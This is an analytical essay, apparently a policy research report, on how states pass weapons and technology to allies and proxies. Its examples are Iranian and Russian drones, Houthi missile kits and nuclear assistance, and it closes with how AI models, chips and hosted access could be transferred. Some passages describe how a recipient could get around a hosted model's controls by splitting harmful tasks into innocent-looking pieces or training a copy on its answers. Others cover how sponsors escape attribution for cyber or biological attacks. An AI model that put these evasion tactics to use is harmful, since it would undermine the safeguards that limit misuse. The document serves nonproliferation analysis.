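Components and samples may be worth more to Iran than a large stock of Russian drones. Antonio Giustozzi, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Judah and colleagues that Iran needed better drones rather than more of them. A European official thought a small shipment would have little effect on the war. But Iranian engineers could take one advanced drone apart and learn from it. A US official told the Associated Press that jet-powered models are much harder to stop without scarce, expensive weapons.

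Russia had good reasons to help Iran. The war raised oil prices, used up American air-defence missiles that Ukraine needed, and let Moscow retaliate against Washington for arming Ukraine. These motives fit Kroenig's prediction that states help the enemies of their enemies. But Russia also limited its help. It had not delivered the fighter jets, and by August the Long War Journal had found no public evidence that Moscow intended to send Iran more advanced long-range air-defence systems, though American and Israeli strikes had devastated the ones Iran had.

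### North Koreans at Alabuga

Alabuga's need for labour may also have given North Korea access to the drone. In June 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that North Korea was considering sending 25,000 workers to the region. That November, according to Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says*, Ukrainian intelligence said Russia planned to employ about 12,000 North Koreans at Alabuga by the end of the year. 38 North's *Alabuga* (2025) described this number as more realistic, partly because new prefabricated dormitories there would hold up to 13,840 people, but said the deployment was still unconfirmed.

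MSMT's later estimate of up to 25,000 North Korean workers across the Russian drone industry looks high. According to Meduza's *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026), the same report puts the number of North Koreans working in Russia in late 2025 at 15,000 to 30,000, including those in other jobs, such as construction. The workers enter on student visas, which helps Russia get around United Nations sanctions. They earn about $7,500 a year on average, and the North Korean government takes most of it.

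Even 25,000 workers would together earn less than $190 million a year, under a quarter of the $800 million that MSMT says North Koreans abroad may have earned in 2025. North Korea may gain more from the skills the workers learn than from their wages. In November 2024, Kim Jong Un ordered his factories to step up production of attack drones. Ukrainian intelligence says the company recruiting the workers is Jihyang Technological Trade, an arms exporter under international sanctions with links to Iranian defence firms.

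What North Korea learns depends on whom it sends and what jobs they do. A worker who fits the same part every shift will not learn to design an engine. Technicians who see the whole production line could learn how to organise one, and experienced assemblers would help them start it. CSIS thinks it more likely than not that North Korean drone engineers have visited Alabuga to study its designs and methods, but says the nature and extent of any involvement in production or design remain unknown. The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026) covers a later study by CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute, which also treats the transfer of expertise as a possibility.

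Alabuga also recruits young women from Africa and South America, often without telling them that they will make weapons. Botswana and South Africa have opened investigations into the recruitment. Some of the women may learn the same skills as the North Koreans, but their governments did not send them for that purpose. North Korea can choose its workers, call them home and assign them to its own arms industry, so it is much better placed to turn what they learn into a weapons programme.

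Russia may also have passed on its newest technology directly. In October 2026, journalists asked Zelensky whether Russia had shared the technology behind its latest jet drones with North Korea, and he replied, "Yes, of course", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Volodymyr Zelensky*. Reuters described the transfer as something he believed may have happened and gave no evidence for it. A transfer is plausible because Russia owes North Korea for shells, missiles and troops, but Ukraine also has a reason to claim one, since it wants South Korea and its allies to see Russia as a threat to them.

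### How a design moves on

Russia could not have become a supplier of Shaheds while it depended on Iranian deliveries. Licensed production gave it a surplus of drones and the ability to modify them, and it learned from the war which modifications worked. The reported shipments to Iran came about two and a half years after regular production began at Alabuga. Iran had little reason to object to those shipments, but it had no obvious way to stop Russia from sharing the drone with North Korea or anyone else.

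Russia might have copied the Shahed without Iran's help, as the United States did. One-way drones are easy to copy because each one that crashes without exploding gives the enemy a sample, and many of their parts are ordinary commercial products. The deal with Iran saved Russia time and gave it a working production line.

Iran could tolerate losing control of the Shahed's design because the drone is a conventional weapon, and Iran had little reason to fear that Russia or North Korea would fire one at Tehran. A government that shared a weapon able to kill millions would have to worry about every later owner.

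Russia also has a larger industrial base than Iran and soon overtook its supplier. A supplier that stays ahead can keep more control by selling parts that the recipient cannot easily make or buy elsewhere. China now has something like this control, because it could slow Russia's production by refusing export licences for certain drone engines and autopilots.

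## What sponsors give armed groups and what they withhold

A sponsor that arms a proxy wants the group to fight the sponsor's enemies, whereas Iran sold Russia a weapon and left Russia to run its own war. Two studies from 2010, Idean Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* and Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps's *Agents of Destruction?*, analyse such sponsorship as delegation, much as economists analyse an employer who cannot fully supervise a worker. The sponsor spares its own troops and can deny involvement. But the group has its own aims, knows more than the sponsor about what it is doing, and may provoke an enemy that then holds the sponsor responsible.

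Iran's support for armed groups has helped draw it into war. It had armed and funded Hamas for years, yet American intelligence reportedly found that the group's attack on Israel in October 2023 surprised senior Iranian officials. The war that followed spread to Lebanon, Syria, Iraq, Yemen and eventually Iran, which Israel bombed in 2025 and again, with the United States, in 2026. Iran's nuclear programme, as well as its proxies, was a reason for those attacks.

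A sponsor can try to keep control by rationing supplies. When the United States gave Syrian rebels anti-tank missiles, fighters reportedly had to film each launch and return the spent tubes before they got more. Washington also refused them portable anti-aircraft missiles, which terrorists could have used against airliners. A sponsor can also send advisers, who train the group and report on it, or rely on the group's need for a part that nobody else will supply.

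### From finished missiles to kits

Iran has sent advisers to the Houthis and supplies parts they cannot make. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* documents the group's supply lines using about 150 interviews and a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. When the Houthis took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. They captured the army's ballistic missiles, including North Korean Scuds, but had probably used these up by mid-2017. From about 2018 they relied on Iranian-designed missiles and drones.

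At first Iran mainly sent the Houthis finished weapons. Around 2020, UN investigators and other experts noticed that some Houthi missiles and drones were more crudely built than earlier Iranian-made ones, which suggested that the Houthis were assembling them in Yemen. Parts and raw materials made up about 35% of recorded seizures by 2020 and more than 80% of seized items in 2024 and 2025.

Some of that increase may reflect where officials were searching. After air strikes damaged the Houthi-held port of Hudaydah, more ships went to government-held Aden, where customs officers could search commercial cargo for hidden components. The number of ships calling at Aden rose from 187 in the first half of 2024 to 265 in the first half of 2025, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). But the Houthis were also importing machinery. In August 2025 Yemeni officials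 stopped a shipment of 44 containers, one of dozens that year that included computer-controlled lathes, welding robots and equipment for making circuit boards.

Iran's most advanced technology still arrives by sea. In June 2025 Yemeni forces seized 750 tons of weapons and supplies from a traditional cargo boat sailing from Djibouti. The boat carried at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than 50 of the seeker heads that guide missiles to their targets, and an anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months earlier. Officials, citing the crew, said the boat had made the trip 12 times in 18 months.

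The British group Conflict Armament Research examined more than 800 components from such seizures. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that only 5% came from Iran and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. This is compatible with the Century Foundation's figure of 21% for 2021–25, because the foundation counted whole weapons as well as parts, and an Iranian missile may contain mostly foreign electronics. Labels matched parts to missiles using Iran's names for the missiles, not the Houthis', so whoever packed the kits apparently cared more about correct assembly than about hiding Iran's role.

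The Houthis can make missile bodies, fuel and explosives, but they depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems, motors and fins. This is probably more because Houthi industry is limited than because Iran is cautious about sharing. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech* quotes Fabian Hinz, an analyst at Conflict Armament Research, who says Iran has shared even the Kheybarshekan, one of its most advanced ballistic missiles. Iran may also benefit from letting the Houthis try out its designs. The Houthis used two long-range drones that experts believe are Iranian before Iraqi militias paraded the same models.

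Hezbollah, Iran's oldest major proxy, went through a similar change. Israel repeatedly bombed shipments of finished missiles on their way through Syria, and Israeli officials say Iran then sent guidance kits to make rockets already in Lebanon more accurate. Hezbollah also passes on what it has learned to the Houthis, whom its advisers began working with around 2006. UN experts credited the Houthis' rise partly to training by Hezbollah, Iran's Quds Force and Iraqi specialists, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran and Hezbollah enabled Houthis rise says UN report* (2024). Confidential sources told the UN panel in 2025 that Hezbollah's missile and drone operatives were still advising the Houthis, although an Iranian general had reportedly left Sana'a.

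Outsiders can do less about kits than about finished missiles. Wolf-Christian Paes, who served on the UN panel from 2018 to 2023, said that manufacturers had exported components legally to China and smugglers had then taken them to Yemen (Gornall 2026, *The supply chains and gaps in export controls that make it easier*). He warned that blocking Iran's supplies alone might not end the threat. Customs codes often cannot distinguish a civilian part from one suited to a missile, according to a newer UN report summarised by the anti-Houthi outlet Khabar News Agency (2026, *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي*). In November 2026 the Security Council voted unanimously to try to cut off these parts and chemicals (Kossaify 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*).

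### The attacks on Red Sea shipping

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in late 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. The Century Foundation counts more than 115 complex attacks on commercial and naval vessels by October 2025. The attackers often surrounded a ship with small boats before hitting it with drones or missiles. They had sunk four ships by July 2025, two of them that month.

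The economic damage was out of proportion to the number of ships lost. The UN panel says traffic through the Suez Canal, which normally carries about 15% of world trade, fell by 70%. Ships went around Africa instead, which added about two weeks and 6,000 nautical miles to each voyage. The average cost of moving a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024, though the panel does not separate the effect of the attacks from other causes. The panel also says Egypt lost around $800 million a month in canal fees. That seems too high, because a 70% drop in the canal's earlier revenue of about $10 billion a year would be a loss of roughly $580 million a month.

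The Houthis stopped their attacks in November 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza, but resumed them in 2026. By September they had advanced rapidly and taken control of the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, the southern entrance to the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia to a big* (2026). The group, which had no long-range missiles of its own 12 years earlier, could now threaten one of the world's main trade routes.

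### How much control Iran kept

The Houthis took at least a month to join in after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and The National's *More weapons less action what are the Houthis up to* (2026) describes them as largely restrained after a truce in April. They had fought much harder over Gaza. Iran may have asked them to wait, but AlTaher reports that they have tried to present themselves as Iran's ally instead of its proxy. If they chose to delay, supplying them with parts they could get nowhere else did not make them obey Iran, even when Iran was under attack.

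The Houthis also supply others. The UN panel reports growing cooperation with Al-Shabaab, the Somali affiliate of al-Qaeda, including weapons smuggling and training in drones and homemade bombs. One detained Somali said he had helped nearly 400 people travel to Yemen for training and that two Houthi engineers had taught fighters in Somalia. Documents found on him supported his account, but the panel had no arms expert at the time and could not visit Houthi territory. *Houthis increase smuggling networks in African conflicts* (Shehadi, 2026) says the Houthis are also believed to be smuggling weapons with Sudan's army.

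The panel reports no transfer of long-range missiles to Al-Shabaab. The Houthis may be sharing only what they can spare, as sponsors often do. Iran would gain little from a stronger al-Qaeda affiliate, so the Houthis' onward transfers to Al-Shabaab probably serve their own interests in money and regional influence more than Iran's interests.

Russian technology seems to have travelled along the same network. The best-documented case is the Russian navigation unit in the drone that hit the British base in Cyprus. Soliday (2026), in *The Russia-Iran Partnership*, describes drone wreckage in Dubai with Cyrillic writing on the airframe, and thinks Russia probably sent that drone to Iran or one of its regional partners. Joja (2026), in *Russia's Wartime Support for Iran*, says Iran passed its proxies Russian components for fibre-optic drones, which are immune to radio jamming because they receive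 commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. Joja's short policy memo gives no evidence of this transfer.

### Weapons that sponsors have kept back

No state is known to have deliberately given a nuclear weapon to a non-state group. The same appears to be true of chemical and biological weapons, although small transfers of these would be easier to hide. Syria, a close partner of Hezbollah, had more than a thousand tonnes of chemical weapons material when it agreed to disarm in 2013, but no one has publicly confirmed that it gave Hezbollah any. The two best-known non-state users of chemical weapons made their own. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Islamic State produced mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. A senior Aum member testified that a Russian official had sold the sect plans for making sarin, but the official denied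 it, and such a sale would have been corruption more than sponsorship.

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for nuclear restraint. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state could not avoid retaliation by having terrorists deliver the bomb, because the state would not stay anonymous. They examined a decade of terrorist attacks and found that investigators were more likely to identify the group responsible when more people died. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports their identification rates as 40% for attacks that killed at most four people, 73% for those that killed more than 100, and 97% for those that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

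Identifying the group would then lead investigators to its sponsor. Most groups have only one or two sponsors, and a government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it knew well, which makes the connection easier to find. Lieber and Press wrote in *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center summary of their argument, that Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The number of such sponsors grew when the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, but it is still small.

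A leader considering such a gift has to weigh the chances that investigators identify the group, that they identify the sponsor, and that the victim punishes the sponsor. Lieber and Press's percentages cover only the first. If that chance is 97%, and each later step has a 90% chance of following the one before it, the sponsor has a 79% chance of suffering devastating retaliation. Using the worldwide figure of 73% for the first step lowers the result to 59%, which is still a risk few leaders would accept.

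The third chance, that of punishment, may be the weakest part of the argument. *Article Review 25* (Leah 2013) notes that Lieber and Press cite the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that the United States would punish a sponsor, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A sponsor with a nuclear arsenal might expect the victim to hesitate, and if it put the chance of punishment at only 10%, the total risk would fall to about 9%. It would have to be very confident in that estimate, though, since a victim that had just lost a city might accept great danger to retaliate.

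The statistics have limits too. A rate of 97% could come from a single unsolved attack among about 35, in which case a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 85% to almost 100%. Many terrorists also want credit for their attacks, whereas a group working for a secret nuclear sponsor would try hard to hide. None of the attacks in the data was nuclear. Lieber and Press reply that a nuclear attack would set off a far larger investigation than any before it, which is very plausible.

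A nuclear weapon could also reach terrorists without any government's decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate gift is highly unlikely but thinks terrorists could more plausibly steal highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of it in 2013, and a simple weapon needs only a few dozen kilograms. Leah adds that the material could come from an insider like Khan. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden and reportedly discussed nuclear weapons with him. Deterrence affects these risks only indirectly, because a government that expects blame for a stolen bomb has a reason to guard its stocks.

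Leah also asks why a state would want to give an armed group so much power. A group with a nuclear weapon could defy its sponsor or blackmail it. Even the Houthis, who need Iran's missile motors, have their own aims, and Iran would have far less leverage over a group with a bomb. A sponsor would have this reason for restraint even if nobody could trace the weapon back to it. This may also help explain why states have withheld chemical and biological weapons, whose origins can be harder to trace.

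### Attribution without much deterrence

Iran's support for the Houthis has continued even though it has been public knowledge for years. The UN has reported on it, navies have photographed the cargoes, and Conflict Armament Research found electronics less than two years old in the recent seizures. Sanctions and interceptions harmed Iran, but for a long time the harm was smaller than the benefit of threatening Saudi Arabia, Israel and Red Sea shipping.

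The same is true of the United Arab Emirates, a sponsor on better terms with the West. Armament Research Services' *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* matches attack drones used by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces to a design visible in satellite images of an Emirati test site, and concludes that the UAE very likely supplied the drones directly. Identifying a supplier deters it only if someone is willing to impose a punishment that outweighs the benefit of supplying the weapons.

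Sponsors would probably have less reason to withhold tools for AI-enabled cyberattacks than nuclear weapons, because cyberattacks are harder to trace. Many governments and criminal gangs can carry them out, so investigators start with a much longer list of suspects than after a nuclear explosion. Attackers can also plant false clues. The Russian officers whom the United States later charged with disrupting the 2018 Winter Olympics had made their code resemble North Korean work. The United States did publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disabled computers in British hospitals, but this took seven months and led mainly to sanctions and criminal charges.

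AI could make tracing harder, because code written by a widely available model may reveal little about who asked for it, and an AI system may not leave evidence like the Iranian labels on the Houthis' missile parts. But AI could also help investigators search for patterns in huge amounts of data. Lieber and Press's finding that bigger attacks receive more attention should also apply here, so a sponsor would risk more by helping a group shut down a country's power grid than by helping it steal data. But sponsors have supplied missiles and drones despite near-certain exposure, and they have less reason to withhold cyber tools that are harder to trace and less likely to bring an invasion.

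With an engineered pathogen, investigators may not even know that an attack has taken place. In June 2025, more than five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, a World Health Organization advisory group said most of the available evidence on the virus's origin pointed to spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided. A government that supplied terrorists with a pathogen could withhold evidence in the same way.

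Even an obvious biological attack can take years to solve. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI did not name its suspect, a scientist at an American army laboratory, until 2008. In 2011, a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. The attack killed too few people to be included in Lieber and Press's figure of 97%, which has a threshold of ten deaths.

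Genetic analysis may narrow the search for the laboratory responsible. In a 2020 research competition, the best computer models ranked the correct laboratory in their top ten for about 95% of engineered DNA samples. However, the models were trained on DNA that laboratories had shared openly, which would not include samples from a secret weapons programme. The programme's scientists could also imitate another laboratory's methods.

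If a sponsor expected to escape blame, its main reason to withhold a contagious pathogen would be the risk of infecting its own people. That risk would deter a government less if it had secretly prepared a vaccine, and would hardly apply to anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person.

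## What an AI transfer would consist of

A supplier could share AI with an ally or a proxy in several forms, and the form largely determines how much control the supplier keeps. It could hand over a model's weights, let the recipient use a model on the supplier's own computers, or provide the chips and data centres to run one. It could also send experts to teach its methods, sell weapons that contain AI, or keep the AI and share only its output, such as a list of targets or a flaw it has found in an enemy's software.

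| Form | What the recipient needs | Can the supplier watch its use? | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How easily can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips, electricity and a few engineers | No | No | Very easily, by copying a file |
| Hosted access | A network connection | Yes | Yes, at once | By sharing its account, until the supplier notices |
| Chips and data centres | Electricity, cooling, technicians and a model to run | Partly, if the chips report their location | Only by ending repairs and updates | One chip at a time, losing each one it passes on |
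| Trained staff and methods | Chips, data and able students | While the staff are there | It can recall the staff but not the lessons | Slowly by teaching, quickly if the methods are in writing |
| Weapons with AI built in | Crews and launch equipment | Only if the weapon reports back | Only by ending supplies and updates | One weapon at a time, unless someone extracts the software |
| Finished outputs | The means to act on them | No | No, though many go out of date | Very easily |

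With hosted access, the supplier can read the recipient's requests, ration them, and refuse certain kinds of work. A recipient can get around some of these controls by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. It can also train its own model on the hosted model's answers. This copy would usually be weaker, but the supplier could not switch it off.

Chips are easier to track than weights because weights can be copied onto a drive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips, and add features that reveal a chip's location. The proposal is meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but a supplier could use the same features to check that an ally had not resold its chips. The supplier would need control over the chips' built-in software, which a government that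 buys its own chips abroad may not have.

Visiting experts can report on the recipient's work, but what they can usefully teach depends on how many chips the recipient has. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one, so a recipient with few chips would gain little from learning how to train one. It would probably gain more from learning how to adapt an existing model to a new task.

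A drone that recognises targets by itself carries a small model on an onboard chip. The supplier can treat the drone like any other munition and refuse to send more. But while a captured engine can power only one drone at a time, someone who takes a drone apart and extracts the software can install it on any number of similar drones.

Finished outputs need the least computing power of all. Many lose their value quickly because targets move and companies fix flaws in their software. A recipient that relies on them has to keep getting new ones from the supplier, much as a buyer of one-way drones has to reorder. A design for a toxin or pathogen would not go out of date this way, so a supplier that shared one would give up control permanently.

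### What nuclear help achieved

Nuclear assistance also took several forms, and it has a long enough history to ask whether it worked. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimated the effect of sensitive nuclear assistance on the hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons, meaning the chance that a state without them obtains them in a given year. Across 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, the hazard was 711% higher (about eight times as high) for states that had received help than for similar states that had not. Among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, it was 338% higher (about 4.4 times as high). The smaller figure is the fairer test because it compares recipients with other states that were also trying to build a bomb.

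Both estimates rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and only Israel, China and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance first. When Kroenig removed any two of these three from the data, the effect was no longer statistically significant. His standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 2.3 to 28 times for all countries and about 1.1 to 17 times for those with active programmes. Sensitive assistance therefore appears to make acquisition more likely, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

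Suppliers may also have chosen recipients that were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, and the estimate rose to about 13 times. That method cannot adjust for things he did not measure, such as how determined a government was.

Domestic industry had an even larger estimated effect than foreign help. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the hazard of a similar country that did not. Foreign help with ordinary research or power reactors did not raise the hazard.

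The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that recipients gain much. His 2005 article *Ringing In Proliferation* argued that Iran, North Korea and Libya could not cut their development times significantly because they lacked tacit knowledge. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* goes further and argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. The plans Khan stole were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or dimension. URENCO had already abandoned the design. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Khan himself said the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how."

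Montgomery adds that all of Khan's customers used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies find their programmes and helped saboteurs damage Iran's. He concludes that the spread of Khan's centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. This seems too strong in Iran's case, because Iran eventually equipped its Natanz plant with Khan's type of centrifuge. Iran might have built a simpler design more quickly, but it struggled to make reliable parts even with drawings to follow.

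Kroenig's and Montgomery's findings are easier to reconcile if the kind of help matters. In each of Kroenig's three successful cases, the supplier's experts worked directly with the recipient's. In Pakistan, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully operational. Libya and Iran got mostly drawings, parts and occasional advice. Montgomery treats North Korea as an exception because it soon made its own centrifuges, but it had also received coaching.

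### How much skill a model can supply

The distinction between drawings and coaching is less clear for AI. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and store, copy and transfer in documents or computer files. Soviet spies obtained this kind of knowledge when they stole American bomb blueprints during the Second World War. Model weights are also stored in computer files, but a person who runs them gets something closer to a colleague than a blueprint, because the model can try a solution, detect that it failed, and work out why.

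For work that people do entirely at a computer, the weights can therefore supply much of the tacit knowledge that Montgomery says recipients lack. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3*, its description of a model it released in July 2026, that the model can carry out long engineering projects with little human supervision. The company reports a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete real technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. A recipient with few skilled programmers could use such a model to write control software for drones or search an enemy's programs for flaws.

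Weapons that depend on physical work are harder to transfer through AI. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of surveys and interviews with specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They expected AI to speed up research and design but leave most later obstacles in place. A nuclear programme would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A biological one would have to grow organisms and keep them alive until they reached the target, and a chemical one would need large amounts of controlled ingredients. Most of the specialists thought AI would do more for states with strong technical programmes than for beginners, who might not be able to carry out the instructions.

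The point about materials will hold however good the models become, but the one about skill may hold up less well because the study appeared ten months before Kimi K3. That model accepts images, so a technician could photograph a faulty part and ask what went wrong. This would replace some of the advice Chinese technicians gave in Pakistan, though an on-site adviser could also do the work himself and notice problems nobody had thought to photograph.

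Secrecy also limits what people can learn from a model. Bajema and Zarka note that little relevant data exists on turning biological agents into weapons, so a model trained on public material will have learned little about it. A government with its own weapons programme could fill that gap by training a model on decades of test results, failed batches and repair records. If it then shared the model, it could pass on experience that suppliers used to convey by sending people. No government is publicly known to have done this, but such a transfer would be much closer to sensitive nuclear assistance than the transfer of an ordinary commercial model is.

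Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it could help a state design centrifuge parts but could also help inspectors find the building where the state uses them.

### From one file to thousands of agents

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Capability and chips spread differently. For example, Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them take up four bits each. If all of them did, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, but extra data and some parts stored more precisely bring the download to 1.56 terabytes, according to the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

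The file fits on a two-terabyte portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Storing it takes almost no effort. By contrast, the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* points out that maintaining nuclear weapons requires an elaborate system of people and equipment that costs millions or even billions of dollars a year.

Running the model takes much more. The chips have to hold all of the weights in memory, even though the model uses only 104 billion parameters to process each token, or short piece of text. A user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, estimated that one copy needs about 21 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This is plausible, since each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and 20 would barely hold the file. At roughly $30,000 each, 21 chips would cost about $630,000. The same user suggested linking 16 of Nvidia's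 small DGX Spark computers instead, which would cost around $64,000 at their launch price of about $4,000 each. A well-funded armed group could afford either option, though the Sparks would run the model slowly and for few users.

These are close to the minimum needed just to load the model. For practical use, Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more linked accelerators (chips designed for AI), according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. One such system can serve many AI agents at once because its chips can process requests from different agents together. But each agent also needs memory for its own work, which can run to a million tokens.

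The number of agents that 64 accelerators can serve depends on the type of chip, the length of the agents' tasks and how fast they have to work. If 64 accelerators can serve 100 to 1,000 agents, then running 10,000 agents would take 640 to 6,400 accelerators. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $19 million to $192 million. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use one to ten megawatts of electricity.

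Moonshot's prices for hosted access give a rough check on these figures. The company charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes. An agent writing 50 tokens a second without a break would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, costing about $65. Ten thousand such agents would cost around $650,000 a day, or $237 million a year, not counting charges for the text they read. The price includes Moonshot's profit, so it doesn't show what the computing itself costs, but it also points to a sum that most armed groups and some governments could not pay.

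Anyone can therefore obtain the weights for almost nothing, but running thousands of agents requires an industrial facility. Recipients that already have data centres so have an advantage, as countries with steel mills and power stations do in Kroenig's figures.

Limited computing power offers less protection than a shortage of uranium, however. A bomb requires a minimum amount of uranium, but a country with half the chips it wants can still run half the agents. Ten agents might be enough to find a serious flaw in a power company's software. A recipient could also rent chips from companies abroad. Those companies could monitor it or cut it off, though they might not know who their customer was. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also likely to fall as chips and models become more efficient.

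### Why a supplier would prefer hosted access

A supplier that wants leverage has good reasons to keep the weights and provide only hosted access. A client that depends on that access has to stay on good terms with the supplier, as Russia once had to with Iran for drones and still does with North Korea for shells. The supplier can raise the price, cut off the service during a quarrel, or let the client use the model to defend its territory but not to plan an attack. It can also record every request, while no sponsor has a similar record of how the rifles and rockets it supplies are used.

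Hosted access also keeps the model away from third parties, including the supplier's enemies. If an ally with a copy of the weights is careless or loses a war, those enemies may get the model, and they could study it for weaknesses or use it themselves.

War is the most likely reason for a supplier to give up these advantages. An enemy could cut cables, jam satellite links or bomb the data centres that serve the client, so the client would want a copy that runs on its own territory. A supplier that expected attacks on its own data centres might also want an ally to hold a copy, for the same reason that Iran may have benefited from having a Shahed factory in Russia.

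A client may also distrust its supplier. Russian troops lost access to Starlink when its American operator blocked them, and a client may fear that its own supplier could do the same in a crisis. It may also not want a foreign power to read its war plans. If a rival supplier offers the weights, or a good enough model is free to download, the client can refuse hosted access. The supplier must then share the weights or lose its influence.

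Saving chips could be another reason for the supplier to give away the weights. Every agent that a client runs on hosted access takes up chips that the supplier could use at home, whereas giving the client a copy of the weights takes up almost none. Giving away the weights can also make the supplier harder to blame. Hosted access leaves records that connect the supplier to what the client did, while a client with its own copy can act without contacting the supplier.

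If a model is stolen, the government no longer decides who gets it. An insider like Khan would need only access to the file and a way to smuggle it out, not a network of factories, to sell a model. As with the Tinners' bomb plans, it might never be possible to rule out another copy.

As a compromise between hosting a model and giving it away, a supplier could install sealed computers in the client's country that hold the weights in encrypted form and stop working unless the supplier renews a key. The service would keep running until the key expired, even if the cables were cut, but a client with skilled engineers and plenty of time might break the seal.

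The supplier could also weaken the model before sharing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of K3's successor. A developer has to do this before release because it cannot change copies that others have already downloaded. A recipient with suitable data and enough chips could try to train the missing skills back in.

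A supplier that hands over its best weights may still keep some influence if its models are improving quickly, because the client's copy stays the same and the client may want the next version within a year or two. Iran kept some influence over Russia in this way until Russia could design better drones itself. A client with enough chips and trained staff could eventually develop better AI models itself.

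## AI capabilities that autocracies have already passed on

Chinese companies sell surveillance systems and satellite services abroad, and they publish some of the world's best models for anyone to download. No public evidence shows that an autocracy has given an ally the weights of a secret, highly capable model.

### Surveillance systems

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a working paper by Beraja, Kao and colleagues revised in 2025, covers 1,636 international deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. Its researchers started from the sources behind a report by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, then searched company websites and news coverage for more deals and had a person check each one. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals (15%), followed by the United States with 215 (13%). China had 158 deals for "smart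 city" systems, which authorities can use to watch whole districts, and Germany had 124.

The two leading exporters had different customers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Supplier | Deals per established democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
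| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Autocracies and weak democracies made about a quarter of their deals with Chinese suppliers, compared with less than a tenth for established democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies made the rest of their deals with suppliers in other countries, so they would still have had plenty of sellers to choose from if every Chinese firm had refused them.

Autocracies tend to be poorer, which affects what they buy and from whom, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for each buyer's wealth and distance from China and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. After these adjustments, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The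 same calculation for the United States gives a difference close to zero.

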